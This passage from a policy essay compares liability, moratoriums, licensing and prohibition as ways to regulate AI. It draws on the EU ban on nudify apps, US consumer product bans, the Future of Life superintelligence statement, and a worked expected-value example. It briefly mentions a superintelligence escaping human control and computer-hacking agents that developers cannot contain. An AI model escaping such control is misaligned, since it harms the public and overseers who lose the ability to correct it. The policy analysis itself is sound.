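Only the first rule prohibits a type of product. Under the second, a general-purpose image generator can stay on the market if its developer adds proper safeguards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises developers to filter their training data and to screen users' requests and the resulting images. A regulator would have to decide whether those precautions were reasonable, much as a court does in a negligence case.

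That question is especially difficult for open models. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the agreement, warned that the ban could reach too far. The group argued that developers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when someone else gets around them. That rule is fair to a developer who can't see how people use a downloaded model. But if almost anyone can remove a safeguard in minutes, a regulator could reasonably say it was never adequate.

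The Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until January 8, 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can also go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Working through these companies may achieve more than the fines, since an anonymous app maker abroad can ignore a fine but still needs a way to reach customers.

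### American bans on dangerous products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban a product if it poses an unreasonable risk of injury and no feasible safety standard would protect the public adequately. The second condition makes a ban the last resort, which is appropriate when a repair would save most of the product's value.

Lawn darts met both conditions. Players threw these heavy, metal-tipped darts underarm at a target on the grass. Federal rules first kept them out of toy stores and required warnings, but children kept playing with them. After a dart killed a seven-year-old girl in California, her father campaigned for a ban, which the Commission imposed in 1988. Families lost very little because they had plenty of other garden games.

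The Commission had more trouble with sets of small, powerful magnets that adults used as desk toys. If a child swallows two or more, they can pull together through the walls of the intestine. A 2014 rule kept almost all of these sets off the market, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 2016 because the Commission had not properly weighed the danger against the magnets' usefulness. The sets returned to stores, more children swallowed magnets, and the Commission had to write a new rule in 2022.

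The magnet case shows the risk of requiring the state to justify a ban before it takes effect. It also shows why someone should test that justification, since the magnets had some value as desk toys and the first analysis was incomplete. An agency trying to ban a frontier model would also have to weigh harm against benefit, with far less evidence about either.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

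In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly every mental task. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers. They wanted the prohibition to remain until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

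This is a moratorium despite its name, because it has conditions for ending. But the conditions are very demanding, and the statement doesn't say who would decide whether they had been met. If a third of experts remained unconvinced, one official might see broad agreement and another might not.

In its better-known 2023 letter, the institute asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The request had a short time limit and covered models that engineers could roughly identify, but it was voluntary, and the leading developers didn't stop. The 2025 statement is a call for a legal ban on superintelligence, which is much harder to define. Nobody trains a system labeled "superintelligence", so a statute would have to prohibit some earlier step, such as letting AI systems improve their successors without close human supervision.

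The statement is right to put the burden of proof on developers. Legislators could lift a mistaken halt, but a mistaken release could not be corrected if superintelligence permanently escaped human control. However, legislators would need to replace "broad scientific agreement" with findings that a named body could make.

### The argument for liability over rules

Some scholars would rather rely on liability than write more rules in advance. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) criticize the draft EU act for trying to work backward from every harm that AI might do. For instance, the draft required training data for high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". A developer can't check that without already knowing the truth the data is supposed to represent. The final act requires this only as far as possible, which answers much of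 the objection.

They also doubt that human oversight will catch many failures. A system may produce far more results than people can read, so a rare but serious mistake may never appear in the sample they check. Even if someone notices it, the harm may already have happened.

Kretschmer and colleagues would instead assign liability to whoever can best prevent the problem. In their example, a parking garage uses AI to read license plates. If the country changes its plate design, the developer should have to update the system. If a driver fools the camera with a fake plate, the garage should bear the loss. If users manipulate a chatbot that keeps learning from them, the developer and the company offering it should share liability.

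Both would also have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer couldn't shift that duty to its customers by contract. This rule would work well for a chatbot that keeps repeating a false claim about someone, because a correction prevents most of the later harm, but it would offer little protection from a catastrophe that happens once.

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) observes that AI's risks arguably strain traditional liability, which helps explain why lawmakers in America and Europe have turned to regulation. Shavell's conditions would also predict regulation for harms too large for a company to pay for. Kretschmer and colleagues partly agree, since they accept that society may prohibit some AI systems in advance if their risks resemble those of nuclear technology.

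### Four approaches side by side

| | Liability for damages | Moratorium | Licensing | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge or jury | A legislature, or a court for one company | An agency, or a private body it oversees | A legislature, or an agency with power from one |
| On what evidence | What happened to one victim | Signs of grave danger in a whole class, with doubt about how grave | Tests of one system | Strong reasons to think the class will never be worth its harm |
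| Who has to prove what | The victim proves that the defendant is liable | The state justifies the halt, then developers show that it can end | The developer proves that its system is safe enough | The state justifies the ban |
| When it acts | After an injury | Before further harm, for the whole class at once | Before each release, or before training | Before further harm |
| How it ends | The defendant pays and may carry on | On a date or when someone makes a set finding | When the system passes, although the agency can revoke the license | Only if the legislature or agency repeals it |
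| Typical error | The harm is larger than anyone can pay for | It ends with nothing learned, or lasts after the danger has gone | A dangerous system does well in the test, or a good one fails | It catches useful systems that nobody had in mind |

Moratoriums and licensing both put some of the burden on developers, but they suit different gaps in knowledge. Licensing works when people know how to test for the danger but don't yet know which systems have it. A moratorium is more useful when nobody has a reliable test but some months of research might produce one.

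### An example with numbers

Suppose nobody knows whether a new class of AI systems is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and worth $20bn to the public, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case releasing it would cost the public $300bn.

A moratorium might settle whether the class is safe. If it is, the delay would have cost $4bn, and if it isn't, the halt would continue. A licensing agency could instead run a test that costs $1bn. Using this test, the agency would wrongly refuse 20% of safe systems and approve 10% of unsafe ones, and the same error rates apply to the class in this example.

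| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.9 × $20bn − 0.1 × $300bn | −$12bn |
| Prohibition | Nothing gained or lost | 0 |
| Licensing | 0.9 × 0.8 × $20bn − 0.1 × 0.1 × $300bn − $1bn | $10.4bn |
| Moratorium that settles the question | 0.9 × ($20bn − $4bn) | $14.4bn |
| Moratorium with a half chance of settling it, and a continued halt otherwise | 0.5 × $14.4bn | $7.2bn |

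Releasing the class of systems is the worst choice, even though the class is probably safe. Liability might not prevent the release, since a developer can't lose more than it owns.

The moratorium beats licensing if it is certain to settle the question, but loses if the chance of that is only 50%. The two break even at a chance of about 72%, which is $10.4bn divided by $14.4bn. Supporters of a moratorium therefore need to say what people would learn during it and why they would probably learn enough to settle the question. Saying that researchers need more time to study the risks is too vague to justify a figure near 72%.

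What happens when the research fails matters just as much. If the moratorium expires on a fixed date and companies release the systems anyway, the public has paid for the delay and still faces the danger. That outcome is worth −$15.6bn:

0.9 × $16bn − 0.1 × $300bn = −$15.6bn

If the two outcomes are equally likely, the moratorium is worth −$0.6bn, slightly worse than a permanent ban. California's halt on talking toys has the same weakness, although the potential harm from toys is far below $300bn.

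A better plan is to use the licensing test if the moratorium doesn't settle the question. This fallback is worth $7.5bn, less than licensing at the start, because the delay has reduced the value of safe systems to $16bn. If the moratorium has an even chance of settling the question, the plan is worth the average of $14.4bn and $7.5bn, or about $11bn, which is slightly better than licensing alone. With this fallback, the moratorium needs only about a 42% chance of settling the question to be the better choice.

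The value of licensing also depends heavily on how much harm an unsafe release would do. If a release would cost $3tn instead of $300bn, the 10% of unsafe systems that pass the licensing test would cost $30bn in expectation. Licensing would then be worth −$16.6bn, and even a prohibition would be better. The same test might be adequate for chatbots that give bad financial advice but far too weak for models that could help start an epidemic.

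These calculations overstate the moratorium's value in one respect. They assume that research gives either the correct answer or none, whereas real research can give the wrong answer. If the research wrongly cleared an unsafe class one time in ten, the moratorium would lose $3bn of its expected value, as licensing does. Even a moratorium that always produced an answer would then be worth only $11.4bn.

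### Choosing and combining them

In the example, a prohibition is never better than a moratorium that keeps the class halted until someone shows that it is safe. But the example leaves out the cost of running the moratorium. Suppose there were a 1% chance that research into apps that digitally undress people in photos would reveal a version worth $1bn. The search would be worth at most $10m, so spending $50m on it would be a waste. A prohibition also gives investors a reason to put their money elsewhere, whereas a moratorium may encourage them to wait.

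Licensing is a better choice for companion chatbots for teenagers. An agency could run thousands of simulated conversations, check how often each chatbot encouraged self-harm, and approve the ones that did well. It could limit approval to certain ages, much as Scherer's proposed agency could certify a system only for certain settings. Teenagers could keep a fairly safe chatbot while the agency refused a dangerous one. The simulations wouldn't show whether months of friendship with a chatbot make a child lonelier, so the agency would also need to follow users after approval.

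The case for a moratorium is stronger for agents that can break into computers, because the attacks of 2026 suggest that developers don't yet know how to contain them reliably. Containment is also a fairly specific problem that research might solve within a year or two. Once it does, the legislature could require a license for each new agent instead of letting the moratorium expire with nothing in its place. Maryland did something similar when it replaced liability for certain handguns with a board that decides which handguns companies may sell.

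Congress could build this sequence into the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The Energy Department would still have 360 days to study the systems and recommend licensing rules, but the most dangerous agents would stay off open networks during that time. If the department found a reliable containment test, passing it would become the condition for a license. If it didn't, Congress would have to vote on whether to continue the halt, with the department's evidence available to it.
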